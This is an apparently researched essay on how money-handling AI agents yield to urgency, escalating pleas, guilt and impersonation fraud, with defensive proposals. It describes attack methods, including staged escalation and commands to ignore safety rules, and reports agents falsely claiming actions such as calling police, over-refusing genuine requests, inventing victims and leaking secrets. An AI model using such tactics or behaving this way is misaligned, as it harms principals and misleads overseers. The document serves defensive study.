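Repeatedly telling a language model to hurry can make it more willing to agree to a deal, even if it isn't told how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes job offer negotiations between two copies of the same model, one playing the hiring manager and the other the candidate. They had to agree on seven things, including the salary, start date and location. Each had a secret table of how many points every outcome was worth to it, and each could walk away to an alternative worth 4,500 points. They had four, five or six minutes, and the software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken aloud, but neither model had a clock.

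When the researchers told GPT-5.1-chat-latest the time limit only at the start, it reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message came with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left", it reached a deal in 97 of 300. In a third version, the researchers replaced the countdown with "Deadline approaching-act with urgency". This produced even more deals, although the wording stayed the same from the first minute to the last.

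The countdown mainly made models accept the kind of offer they would otherwise have kept negotiating over. After allowing for the time limit and the value of the offer, the odds that a model would accept were more than six times as high with the countdown as without it. The countdown didn't lead the models to make better offers. The average first offer was worth 20,046 points to the two sides together with the countdown and 20,088 without it.

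Accepting was usually sensible in this game. The deadline was real, and a typical final offer was worth about 19,500 points to the pair, compared with 9,000 if both had taken their alternatives. The urgent reminder therefore pushed the models towards a better result. But an agent deciding whether to give away a principal's money may face a false deadline, and the principal loses money if the agent wrongly agrees. The study was also about bargaining rather than giving, so nobody in it claimed to be in need and the models had no story to check.

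The urgent reminder included an instruction to act, so the model may just have done what it was told. A later experiment provides some evidence for this. The researchers repeated the total time limit at every turn without showing how much was left, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal 6.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% without the repetition and 23% with a countdown. Repeating the limit was therefore much less effective than showing the deadline getting closer. The experiments can't separate the effect of the urgent reminder's instruction from the effect of stating that the deadline was close. The software added the reminder to each message, and a model might give less weight to the same words from a stranger who wants money.

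The effect of a countdown varied widely between models. With a countdown, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 45% to 72%, while Qwen3-8B's, with its reasoning turned off, stayed at about 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal with or without a countdown. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

The explanations for why people act hastily may apply only partly to a model. Loewenstein describes con artists who hurry people because feelings fade, but a plea stays in a model's conversation word for word. Making the agent wait an hour is therefore unlikely to help unless it uses the hour to find something out. Stajano and Wilson's idea that people in a hurry reason less may apply better to models. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models gave shorter responses when users said they were in a hurry, although the effect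 varied with the model and the difficulty of the task. A shorter response could leave out any check of whether the deadline is real.

An agent may also misjudge whether it has time to check. When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the minutes, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so it could negotiate well under a limit it could count. When models were told to estimate the remaining time at each move, GPT-5.1-chat-latest's success rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 16.3% to 14.3%. A principal can avoid relying on such estimates by giving the agent a clock and a record of how long its checks usually take. If it is two o'clock, the clinic closes at six and a call takes ten minutes, the agent has time to call even if the deadline is real.

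## Emotional escalation over several messages

In emotional escalation, a requester uses a series of messages to get more than any one of them would. The first request is often too small to argue about, such as $20 for a taxi to the hospital. If the agent pays, the requester says the situation has gotten worse and asks for more. A requester who is refused becomes more upset and may say that the agent will be to blame for whatever happens next.

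Distress that grows after a refusal is weak evidence that the need is real. Frightened people get more upset when they are refused, but a liar can write the same message. A second message that names the hospital ward is more useful, whatever its tone, because it gives the agent a new fact to check.

### Small first requests

Psychologists call the first part of this pattern the foot-in-the-door technique. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported two experiments in which agreeing to a small request made people more likely to agree to a large one. In the first, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. A few days later, the same caller asked if a team of men could spend two hours going through their cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the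 large request.

In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in the front garden. Of the people who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% said yes, compared with 17% of people who hadn't been approached before. An unrelated first request, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised agreement to about 47%. A different person made the second request, so people weren't just being loyal to someone they had already helped. The five groups were small, with about 22 people in each, based on Macmillan Learning's count of 105 women and 7 men in the final analysis.

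Later experiments found a much weaker effect on average. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon pooled them in a 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, roughly the difference between 42% and 58% of people agreeing. The technique worked only for prosocial topics, which would include a plea for help. The time between the two requests made no difference.

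The opposite technique, door-in-the-face, begins with a request so large that people refuse it. JoVE gives the example of an employee who asks for a 30% raise, is refused, and then asks for 10%. The usual explanation is that the smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. The 1984 meta-analysis found that refusing the first request made people slightly easier to persuade (an effect of 0.15), but only when the second request followed quickly. The technique also tends to fail when somebody else makes the second request, according to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*.

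A language model might also give in to a second request after granting a first, but perhaps for a different reason than people do. People may come to see themselves as helpful after they have helped once. A model, however, is continuing a text that includes its earlier payment, and a second payment may be the most natural continuation. Neither the 1966 experiments nor the meta-analysis can show whether this happens in models.

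### A relationship first

Romance scams escalate over a longer period. The scammer eventually asks for money, often for a medical bill or travel, according to Park (2026) in *AI Chatbots Are Now Better Than Humans at Romance Scams*. By then, the relationship has made the victim care more about the scammer's welfare. It also makes the story easier to believe, because the victim thinks they know the person telling it.

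AI can now do the slow work of building trust with a target. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a staged romance scam in which 46% of people installed an app when a chatbot asked, compared with 18% when a human asked. The chatbot ran on Claude and texted participants for a week, and they reported more trust in it than in the human, as Park explains. Installing an app isn't the same as sending money, so the result doesn't show how much a chatbot could have stolen. It also doesn't show how much the relationship added, because both the chatbot and the human built one before asking.

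### How small payments add up

An agent that judges each request alone can spend far more than it would have agreed to at the start. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a requester's father needs treatment worth $5,000, so the expected benefit of helping is $500. The requester asks for $300 and the agent pays. The next day, the requester says that the hospital has found another charge and will not treat him without another $300. The agent can't recover the first payment, and $500 is still more than $300, so it pays again. After five payments it has spent $1,500 for an expected benefit of $500, although each payment was smaller than the expected benefit when the agent made it.

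The agent treated each request as the last one, and so counted the same $5,000 benefit five times. It also kept its estimate that the story was true at 10%, even though a request for more money is evidence about whether it is true. If 20% of honest requesters and 80% of liars ask again after a first payment, the second request lowers the chance that the story is true to about 2.7%. The expected benefit falls to $135, and the agent should stop.

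In some settings, the second request would be much weaker evidence of fraud. A family dealing with a real illness might need money for hospital parking, then a prescription, then a deposit. An agent could ask at the start how much the whole emergency is likely to cost. The requester may honestly not know, but if they give a figure and then keep exceeding it, the agent has a reason to doubt them.

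A series of small payments can also get around a fixed limit. A limit of $320 per payment stops a transfer of $3,000 but allows ten of $300. A limit on the total for each requester prevents this, provided the agent can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

### A hundred dollars to keep

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) turns this kind of persuasion into a game between two language models. One plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser. The other plays someone who has just won $100 in a lottery and should be careful with it, but can spend it on something worthwhile. Each sends up to ten messages, and a third model counts the money the lottery winner gives away. Eight models played 280 games, each facing every other model in both roles.

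GPT-5.2 lost the least money, 4.1% on average, while Mixtral 8x7B lost the most, 37.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader but only the fifth-best at keeping its money. The instructions banned deception and pressure tactics, yet the fundraisers often invented people, organisations and scenes of distress.

Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that asking in steps works far better than asking once. When requesters obtained three or more separate payments, they took 61.4% of the money on average, compared with 22.2% for "single-ask" strategies. However, this comparison groups the games partly by their results. The average payment in the tournament was $20, so three payments would come to about $60 and one to about $20, whatever tactics the requester used. A proper test would assign some requesters to ask in steps and others to ask once.

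*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each side influences the result in a larger version of the game. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games. The holder was told to keep as much of its $100 as possible, though it could donate or invest if it considered that reasonable. The requester could use emotion and urgency but not threats or deception. Both had to write private reasoning before each message.

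The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and the requester's identity explained 2%. Most of the rest was variation between games with the same players. A few extreme agents widened the gap. Three holders (Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) gave away almost nothing, while two others, which the researchers had trained on persuasive conversations, gave away 84% and 43%. Without these agents, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variance and the requester's explained 4%. The holder still mattered more, but the ratio is uncertain and could be from 1.4 to 8.9.

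Wording could matter more than the 2% figure suggests, because all the requesters worked from nearly the same instructions and more than half of their messages relied on building rapport or appealing to emotion. A fraudster who tried thousands of messages and kept the best one might do much better, and Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that optimised requesters could take more.

### What the first payment predicts

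Most games ended near one extreme. The holder gave nothing in 47% of them, everything in 11%, and between half and all of the money in only 3%. The size of the first payment predicted the outcome well. Holders gave everything in 4% of games when the first payment was $5 or less, 80% when it was between $25 and $50, and 95% when it was above $50.

The tournament can't show whether a small payment makes the same holder more willing to pay again, because nobody assigned holders to begin with one. A small first payment was a good sign for the holder, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the foot-in-the-door research. A model that gives a stranger $60 straight away will probably give away the other $40 too, and a model that gives $5 may just tend to give small amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, paid something on the first turn in most games, but only $4.53 on average, and it lost 10.8%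 of its money overall.

Persistence worked on some holders. In 651 games the holder gave nothing on the first turn, but in 159 of those, about a quarter, the holder paid later. Holders who gave in later lost 41.6% of their money on average, slightly more than the 38.5% lost by those who paid on the first turn. Persistence was less useful in the earlier tournament. Sakhawat and Sadab found that 57.5% of payments came in the first three turns, and that a holder who had paid nothing by turn five had less than a 4% chance of paying later.

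The two tournaments' results on refusal also appear to conflict, mostly because refusal was measured differently in each. In the first, holders that asked for proof tended to keep more, while those that explicitly said no tended to keep slightly less. Some of those explicit refusals might have come from holders that had already paid and were trying to stop. In the second, the holders that most often refused the opening request lost the least overall (a rank correlation of -0.73), but refusal meant paying nothing on the first turn, so a holder that asked for proof without paying counted as refusing.

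### One person or a group

In half of the games in the second tournament, the requester had to raise money for one specific person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Appeals for one person raised 19.8% of the money, compared with 22.0% for a group. Part of this gap comes from 35 one-person games in which the requester's software failed at the start, which the researchers counted as zero. Leaving them out raises the one-person figure to about 21.2%.

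The researchers also tested whether the two results were close enough to treat as equivalent, and ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. By contrast, Raiyan found that models deciding only once how much to donate gave more to a named child than to famine victims, with a Cohen's d of 0.22.

The instruction to keep the money is probably one of the main reasons for the different results. Raiyan's models were free to donate, and most gave at least $3 of their $5. Nearly half of the tournament games ended with no payment, and a holder that gives nothing can't show a preference between one person and a group.

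There is little reason to rely on another possible explanation, that the required reasoning weakened any preference. Careful thought seemed to have that effect in the Rokia experiments, but Maier and colleagues' replication didn't find it.

Another problem is that many group appeals also named someone. Requesters named somebody in 79.9% of messages for one person and 43.5% of messages for a group. The experiment therefore tested a difference of about 36 percentage points in the use of names, far less than the contrast between always and never using one. With the failed games left out, the results are compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.08 standard deviations for one-person appeals. If the effect grows in proportion to the use of names, a full contrast could produce an effect of about 0.22, the same as Raiyan's. By this rough calculation, the two studies may not conflict.

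An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions, like those among Raiyan's models. The tournament gave borderline evidence that holders differed in how they responded to the two kinds of appeal. It is good evidence that agents ordered to keep their money give little more when an appeal describes one person instead of a group, but much weaker evidence about an agent whose job is to give money away.

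Urgent wording predicted larger payments, even after controlling for which agents were playing, but naming a person did not. The urgency result fits the earlier finding that reminders to hurry make models more willing to accept a deal, but it doesn't show that urgency caused the payments. The measure counted words such as "now" and "today", which a fundraiser might also use to thank someone for a gift. Gratitude and requests for a specific dollar amount also predicted larger payments, and both become more common once a holder has started paying.

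### Fraud in stages

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests escalation in conditions closer to real fraud. Its benchmark contains 320 simulated tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in which an agent looks after a person's messages, bank accounts and passwords. GPT-5.4 plays the attacker and tries to obtain money or sensitive information, often by posing as someone that person knows.

The researchers wrote the attacks with advice from anti-fraud specialists. The attacker first builds trust, then introduces a problem and makes a series of requests, each with an ordinary explanation. In one example, the attacker poses as the owner's mother and says that his father is in hospital. It first asks for $50 for parking and food, and its requests eventually total more than $1,500. If the agent refuses, the attacker may switch from urgency to emotional pressure. It gives up after five refusals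 in a row.

Every model failed some of the tests. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that ended in an unauthorised payment or a leak of sensitive information. In Chinese, it ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B. In English, it ranged from 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% for Seed 2.0, but the English tests didn't include GPT-6. The agents rarely verified suspicious requests independently, even though their instructions required it.

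A loss of ¥50 and a loss of ¥40,000 count equally in these rates. Models differed much more in average losses than in success rates. In the Chinese tests, GPT-5.4 lost ¥53 (less than $10) per task, while Qwen3-8B lost ¥3,536 (about $500).

Some models resisted attacks much better in one language than in the other. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time in Chinese and 38.8% in English. He et al. conclude that resistance depends on language and culture. However, they designed the two sets of tasks separately, with different scenarios and amounts, so the models may have responded to those differences instead of the language.

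In one conversation, an attacker posing as the owner's mother got GLM-5 to make six payments, which grew from ¥50 to ¥5,000 and totaled ¥10,250, or about $1,400. When the attacker sent a link for connecting a payment account to the hospital's system, GLM-5 said it didn't trust the link and suggested going to the hospital's payment desk. But it didn't become suspicious of the sender, and offered to send whatever money she needed. GLM-5 also told her that it had arrived at the hospital and was looking for a parking space.

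He and colleagues attribute this pattern to agents evaluating each request separately and losing track of the overall risk. Their comparison of attack designs offers some support. The best set of attacks designed by language models succeeded against Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human designs. The models' designs often asked for a large amount immediately instead of building up to it. But they also mentioned personal information that didn't exist and made weaker emotional appeals, so gradual escalation can't explain the whole gap.

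The benchmark's four difficulty levels don't isolate the effect of escalation either. Attacks involve one to three steps at the two easier levels and five to eight at the two harder ones. Success rates rose sharply at the third level, but at that level the attacker also knew more about the owner, and the agent could no longer reach anyone to check the story.

SEA also can't show how much emotion matters, because it mixes distress with impersonation and urgency. An agent that believes it is talking to its owner's mother has a good reason to pay for her parking. Its main mistake is believing the impersonator, and it might have made the same mistake if the impersonator had seemed calm. To measure the effect of distress, researchers would need to keep the identity, facts and amounts the same and change only the emotional language.

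### Guilt in a live test

The clearest reported case of an agent giving in to guilt comes from *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and invented an emergency. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate agents that ran continuously and had their own memory, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* reports that they got one agent to hand over secrets by scolding it for sharing information. Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* describes the agents as "easily guilt tripped into divulging information".

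An agent that has shared something it shouldn't have may owe somebody an apology or a correction, but sharing more secrets won't repair the mistake. If the agent confuses making amends with granting requests, a requester can exploit this by complaining about a real mistake and then asking for something unrelated to fixing it. Similarly, an agent that had wrongly delayed a refund might try to make up for it by approving a much larger one.

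A single case can't show that guilt made the difference. The study found other agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, so this agent might have given the same secrets to someone who asked politely. The researchers were also trying to make the agents fail. Lobstar Wilde's payment isn't an example of escalation, because the man asked only once.

### One model in several tests

A model that resists one kind of appeal may still be vulnerable to another. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same amount to a named child and to famine victims in Raiyan's experiment, and it refused Cesarano and colleagues' offer of $5 to spend. But Lukk found that it was among the models most influenced by the cause of a person's hardship. In the $100 tournament, it gave away 30.2% of its money, more than any other closed commercial model.

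Three models took part in both the tournament and the SEA benchmark:

| Model | Share of its $100 given away | SEA attack success, Chinese | SEA attack success, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.4% | 84.3% | 90.0% |

Qwen3-8B kept its money about as well as GPT-5.4 in the tournament but failed most of SEA's fraud tests. Claude gave away more than twice as much as Qwen in the tournament but was far more resistant to fraud. The percentages measure different things (money in the tournament, successful attacks in SEA), but the order of the models shouldn't change this much if both tests measured one general ability to resist pressure. Perhaps Qwen follows a simple instruction to keep its money but struggles to recognise an impostor when its job is to help.

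Claude's reasoning in the tournament suggests that noticing persuasion isn't enough to resist it. Claude used words such as "guilt", "manipulation" or "urgency" in 21.5% of its turns. Only two other holders, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4, used them more often, and both gave away almost nothing. A given model was less likely to pay on turns where it used such words, but how often a model used them didn't reliably predict whether it would keep its money.

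A low attack success rate can be misleading. In the Chinese SEA tests, Claude claimed 195 times to have done something it hadn't, a category that includes telling the attacker it had called the police. He et al. therefore doubt that all of its apparent resistance is real. GPT-5.4 made only 64 such claims, but its low attack success rate in Chinese partly reflects a tendency to refuse genuine requests too.

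The attacker's method also changed which model looked safer. In another version of the Chinese tests, the attacker added direct commands, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules and send the money immediately. The attack success rate against Claude fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, probably because the commands exposed the attack. The rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%.

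## Prompts and training that change the response

A principal can try to make an agent less responsive to framing by changing its instructions or by training its underlying model. Changing the instructions is much easier. Raiyan tried several instructions on the models that were deciding how much of $5 to donate, and some that sound sensible increased the favouritism towards a named child.

### Lessons, comparisons and warm-up exercises

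In one experiment, half of the prompts included a lesson about the bias, much like the one Small and colleagues gave to human donors. The human donors who read the lesson gave less to the named child. With the lesson, the models gave the named child the same amount as without it but gave the famine victims 18 cents less, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54. This is nearly the opposite of the human result, though Raiyan presents the two as close.

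The models could already define the bias, and did so correctly in 94.5% of Raiyan's probes. The lesson may have failed because it only described how people behave, without presenting the effect as a mistake or telling the models to correct it. The prompt separately told the models to answer as a person would, so a model that applied the lesson while following that instruction would give less to statistical victims. The one exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which gave less to the named child after the lesson and no less to the famine victims.

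Another experiment tried joint evaluation, which had led Kogut and Ritov's students to favour the group. Models that saw only one appeal gave $2.94 to the named child or $2.78 to the famine victims (Cohen's d = 0.14). Raiyan reports that models that saw both gave an average of $2.85. The difference between $2.94 and $2.85 corresponds to a d of only 0.07, and Raiyan concludes that comparison weakened the bias.

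But that compares one appeal with two appeals together, so it doesn't show which victim the models preferred. When the models had to divide a single $5 budget, they gave Rokia $2.47 and a general fund for the food crisis $1.28, and kept the rest. This $1.19 gap is far larger than the 16-cent gap between the separate appeals. The two results needn't conflict, because a donor who slightly prefers one option may give it most of the money. But for an agent with a fixed budget, the size of the split matters. In Lukk's benchmark, comparison also didn't remove the influence of a hardship's cause.

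Raiyan also copied the warm-up exercises from the human research. Models that had just described their feelings about babies, sunsets and kittens gave the named child $3.35, and models that had just done arithmetic gave $2.84. The exercises barely affected gifts to the famine victims. Every model did one exercise or the other, so the experiment can't show whether doing arithmetic lowered gifts or describing feelings raised them. If describing feelings raised them, an agent that handles a run of distressing messages in one conversation might become more generous to the next vivid plea. Starting a new conversation for each request would avoid that.

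Raiyan's summary table of ways to reduce the bias doesn't match these results. It lists teaching as cutting the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, but the gap widened, and 0.19 is the size of the drop in gifts to the famine victims. It lists arithmetic as cutting the effect from 0.51 to 0.08, which Raiyan calls an 84% reduction, but 0.51 is the difference in gifts to the named child between the two exercises, not a measure of the bias. The results Raiyan gives for each experiment are a better basis for choosing a method than the table.

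### Thinking step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often improves performance on mathematics and logic. Raiyan expected it to reduce the bias as well, but only one version removed the bias, and another nearly tripled it.

| Instruction | Named child | Famine victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
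| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | -0.05 |

The "step by step" instruction also told models to consider how many people they could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars, which sounds similar to the instruction that removed the bias. It's therefore hard to say why the first widened the gap and the second closed it. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, but hasn't checked this against what the models wrote.

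There is also reason to doubt it because, as with the distress ratings, the required format put the donation first. A model that followed the format chose the amount before writing any visible reasoning, although some of the models reason privately before they answer. The wording of the instruction may therefore have changed the donations without any reasoning.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With the step-by-step instruction, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a d of 6.37, mostly because it gave the named child $5 every time and its answers hardly varied. GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured the famine victims (d of -1.10), and Granite 3.3 8B treated both the same. A principal would have to test the instruction on the model it plans to use.

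When told to think about lives saved per dollar, the models gave 15 cents more to the named child and 40 cents more to the famine victims than they did with no instruction. Raiyan recommends a similar prompt for any system that allocates aid, which seems reasonable when a charity is choosing between programmes it has already checked. It is riskier for an agent that gets messages from strangers, because the requester supplies the numbers and can look ten times as cost-effective by claiming to feed eighty children instead of eight.

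### Why closing the gap isn't enough

An agent can treat pleas for named and anonymous victims the same and still badly misjudge how likely both are to be true. Suppose 10% of pleas are true, whether or not they name a victim. One agent thinks every plea has a 60% chance of being true. Another thinks the chance is 12% for pleas that name a victim and 8% for the rest. Only the second agent is biased towards named victims, but its estimates are far more accurate. If helping costs $300 and is worth $1,000 when the need is real, the second agent correctly declines every plea, while the first pays them all and spends $300 for every $100 of benefit.

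Two of Raiyan's models, for example, showed no measurable bias because they gave everybody the full $5. An agent can also be right to favor pleas that name a patient. If it sometimes calls hospitals to check, liars may avoid naming a patient, so the pleas that do name one will be true more often.

Measuring judgement requires cases with a known right answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) includes a task in which users pressure an agent to perform an action, and the system reports whether the user passed a verification check. The agent should act if the user passed and refuse otherwise, however hard the user pushes, so its choices show whether it is responding to evidence or giving in to pressure. A similar test for pleas would attach the same moving story to different evidence and count how often the agent paid liars and how often it turned away honest people.

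### Separating the facts from the tone

Emotional tone can change a model's response even when the key facts stay the same. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) measured how strongly six commercial models endorsed users' premature decisions when the users wrote neutrally or in distress. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average endorsement score rose from 27.9 for neutral messages to 41.8 for distressed ones. The effect was large for two Gemini models and not significant for Claude Opus. These users wanted approval rather than money, but an agent reading a plea for money also has to respond to facts mixed with emotion.

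One response is to hide a request's tone from the part of the agent that makes the estimate. The following procedure is a proposal that combines methods researchers have tested on other tasks. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on requests for help.

1. **Extract the facts.** A model reads the message and lists every claim that somebody could check, along with who could confirm it. It writes "the requester says the uncle is in hospital", because "the uncle is in hospital" would turn a claim into a fact. Any deadline goes on the list as another claim, with the name of whoever supposedly set it.
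2. **Set the tone aside.** A fresh copy of the model receives the list but not the message. If something about the tone is evidence, such as the requester having posted the plea publicly under their own name, it goes on the list as a fact.
3. **Estimate *p*.** The fresh copy estimates the chance that the need is real, starting from the share of similar pleas that turned out to be true. It needs to see the amount claimed, since large claims are usually less likely to be true.
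4. **Estimate *B* separately.** Another copy assumes that the hardship is real and estimates how much good the help would do, using past cases instead of the requester's own figure. Ordinary software then multiplies *p* by *B*, applies any extra weight the principal has chosen, and compares the result with the cost.
5. **Repeat the estimates on a neutral rewrite.** A model rewrites the original message in plain prose, keeping every fact. The agent estimates *p* and *B* from both versions and compares them with the estimates from the list.

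Separate copies of the model matter because a model that has just written that $300 would save a man's life may be more likely to believe the man exists.

Suppose the agent estimates *p* at 30% from the original plea for the sick uncle, but at 10% from both the rewrite and the list. If *B* is $2,000, the expected benefit falls from $600 to $200, and a $300 payment is no longer justified. The agent should then check whether the rewrite left out any facts. If it omitted the ward number, some of the higher estimate may have been correct, and the agent should add the ward number to the list. If the facts are the same, the tone probably raised the estimate, and the agent should use the lower figure.

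The first step is the weak point because the model that extracts the facts has to read the plea. It could turn "he's in a really bad way" into "the patient is in critical condition". The neutral rewrite has the same problem, so the agent should keep the original message for anyone who later reviews the decision.

### Tests of neutral rewriting

Weston and Sukhbaatar's *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) has a model rewrite its input without the irrelevant parts, then answer from the rewritten version alone. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this method beat the ordinary approach on factual questions, mathematical word problems and longer pieces of writing when the input contained opinions or irrelevant information. But irrelevant facts are easier to recognise in a maths problem than in a plea, where a seemingly irrelevant detail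 about the requester's landlord may be the only thing anyone can check.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closest to testing a plea for help. Priest had language models rewrite Americans' complaints about banks and other financial companies, each in 36 styles. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts the same while suggesting writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Complaints in styles associated with older, better educated or richer people got slightly better outcomes, but no gap in payment rates was larger than half a percentage point.

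Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 18,000 of these versions in plain, neutral, polite and chronological prose before choosing a remedy. This removed most of the influence of style, shrinking the model's education gap by 94% and its social status gap by 87%. The model remained about as sensitive to the facts. For example, adding a documented bank error still made a payment more likely.

However, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in Jev, a system that gives a probability for each remedy, and did not make individual decisions more stable. Before the rewriting, two versions of one complaint led to different decisions about payment between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Most of this variation was unrelated to the type of writer the style suggested. Averaging the decisions from three standard styles reduced the disagreement by less than one percentage point.

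When an agent compares a plea with its rewrite, some of the differences it finds will therefore be noise. It should first estimate *p* several times from the same text to learn how much the answer varies by chance. If those estimates range from 8% to 14%, a three-point difference between the two versions is within the noise.

Rewriting can also change the facts. Priest asked two other models to compare a sample of rewrites with the original complaints. One found that 3.3% of the rewrites contained a change that could reasonably affect the remedy, and the other found 11.7%. This is a strong reason to use a rewrite as a check on the original rather than a replacement for it. The study also can't show whether rewriting helps an agent tell true claims from false ones, because nobody knew which complaints were accurate.

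### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training applies a similar idea during training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) describes teaching a model to respond to a prompt that contains an irrelevant cue as it would if the cue were absent. The training can match either the model's answers or its internal activity with and without the cue. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested the approach only on sycophancy and jailbreaks.

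For pleas, consistency training would pair a distressed message with a plain version of the same facts and teach the model to make the same decision for both. The target is the model's own answer to the plain version, so if the model already treats too many plain pleas as true, the training will teach it to do the same with vivid ones. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which consistency training increased sycophancy in some models that had been deliberately made sycophantic.

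It can also teach a model to ignore good evidence. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods on two small models that answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". On questions the models got wrong without a hint, they originally followed correct and incorrect hints more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and correct hints lost about as much influence as incorrect ones.

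The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. Hints always came before the question during training, and when wrong hints were placed at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of their influence. An agent typically reads a plea after its instructions, near the end of its input, so training with pleas in one position might not protect it from pleas in another. Varying the position of hints during training made one method more effective against hints at the end, but the model trained with it still didn't learn to tell good hints from bad.

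Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising method. Researchers made hints correct half the time and rewarded the model for the right answer, whether or not the hint was correct. Those models continued to perform well when the hint was correct. An equivalent training set for an agent would contain true and false pleas, each in a vivid and a plain version. Rewarding the right decision would teach the agent to use the evidence, whereas rewarding the same decision every time might only teach it to repeat that decision regardless of the evidence.

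### Learning to give in and learning to refuse

Training an agent for an unrelated purpose can greatly weaken its resistance to pleas. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations about subjects such as charity, health and finance, as a company might when building a fundraising assistant. In the game where the holder starts with $100, the share of the money that the model gave away rose from 12.4% to 83.5%. It paid something on the first turn in 71% of games, up from 14% before the training.

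The same training did little for the model's fundraising. As a requester, the trained model raised 19.8% of its opponents' money, compared with 9.1% for the original. But software failures ended half of the original's games at the start, and without those games it raised about 18%. The company in this example would have an agent that is almost no better at raising money and that gives away its budget.

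The most likely reason is that the model played the persuader in every training conversation, so its training included almost no examples of anyone refusing a request. The short empathetic opening that Sadab and colleagues added to most of its lines may also have contributed. They didn't train a comparison model on conversations that included refusals, so they can't separate these explanations or rule out more general damage. Standard safety tests would probably miss the problem because they use prohibited requests. Sadab and colleagues suggest sending an agent about twenty opening requests and counting how often it pays. In their tournament, this count predicted fairly well which agents would lose the most.

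A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was also trained to refuse, using 842 examples from games in which Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4 had kept all their money. It played against two versions of the same small model, one of them trained to raise money. Its losses fell from 94.8% to 1.0%, and it kept the full $100 in 98% of games. Against the trained fundraiser, it lost 2.1%, compared with 99.0% before it was trained to refuse.

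This shows that refusal is easy to teach. But in every example the model studied, the holder paid nothing and neither side could prove anything about the people in the story. The model therefore could not learn when refusing is wrong, and an agent trained this way would be a poor choice to run a relief fund.

### Rewarding the agent for checking

He and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-8B to investigate, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. GPT-5.4 wrote 48 fraud scenarios and played the attacker. After each conversation it revised the scenario and kept notes on what had worked, so the attacks changed as Qwen3-8B improved.

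Most training of this kind rewards only the final result. He and colleagues also scored every step:

- Calling a contact, searching for information or otherwise checking a claim earned points, with more for stronger checks.
- Sending money, opening saved passwords or submitting a form to the attacker lost points, with larger penalties for more serious actions.
- Resisting a request earned a bonus.
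- At the end, the agent gained 1 point if the attack had failed and lost half a point if it had succeeded.

The training also included about two genuine requests for every three attacks, and rewarded the agent for carrying out the genuine requests correctly. Without them, the agent could easily have scored well by refusing everything.

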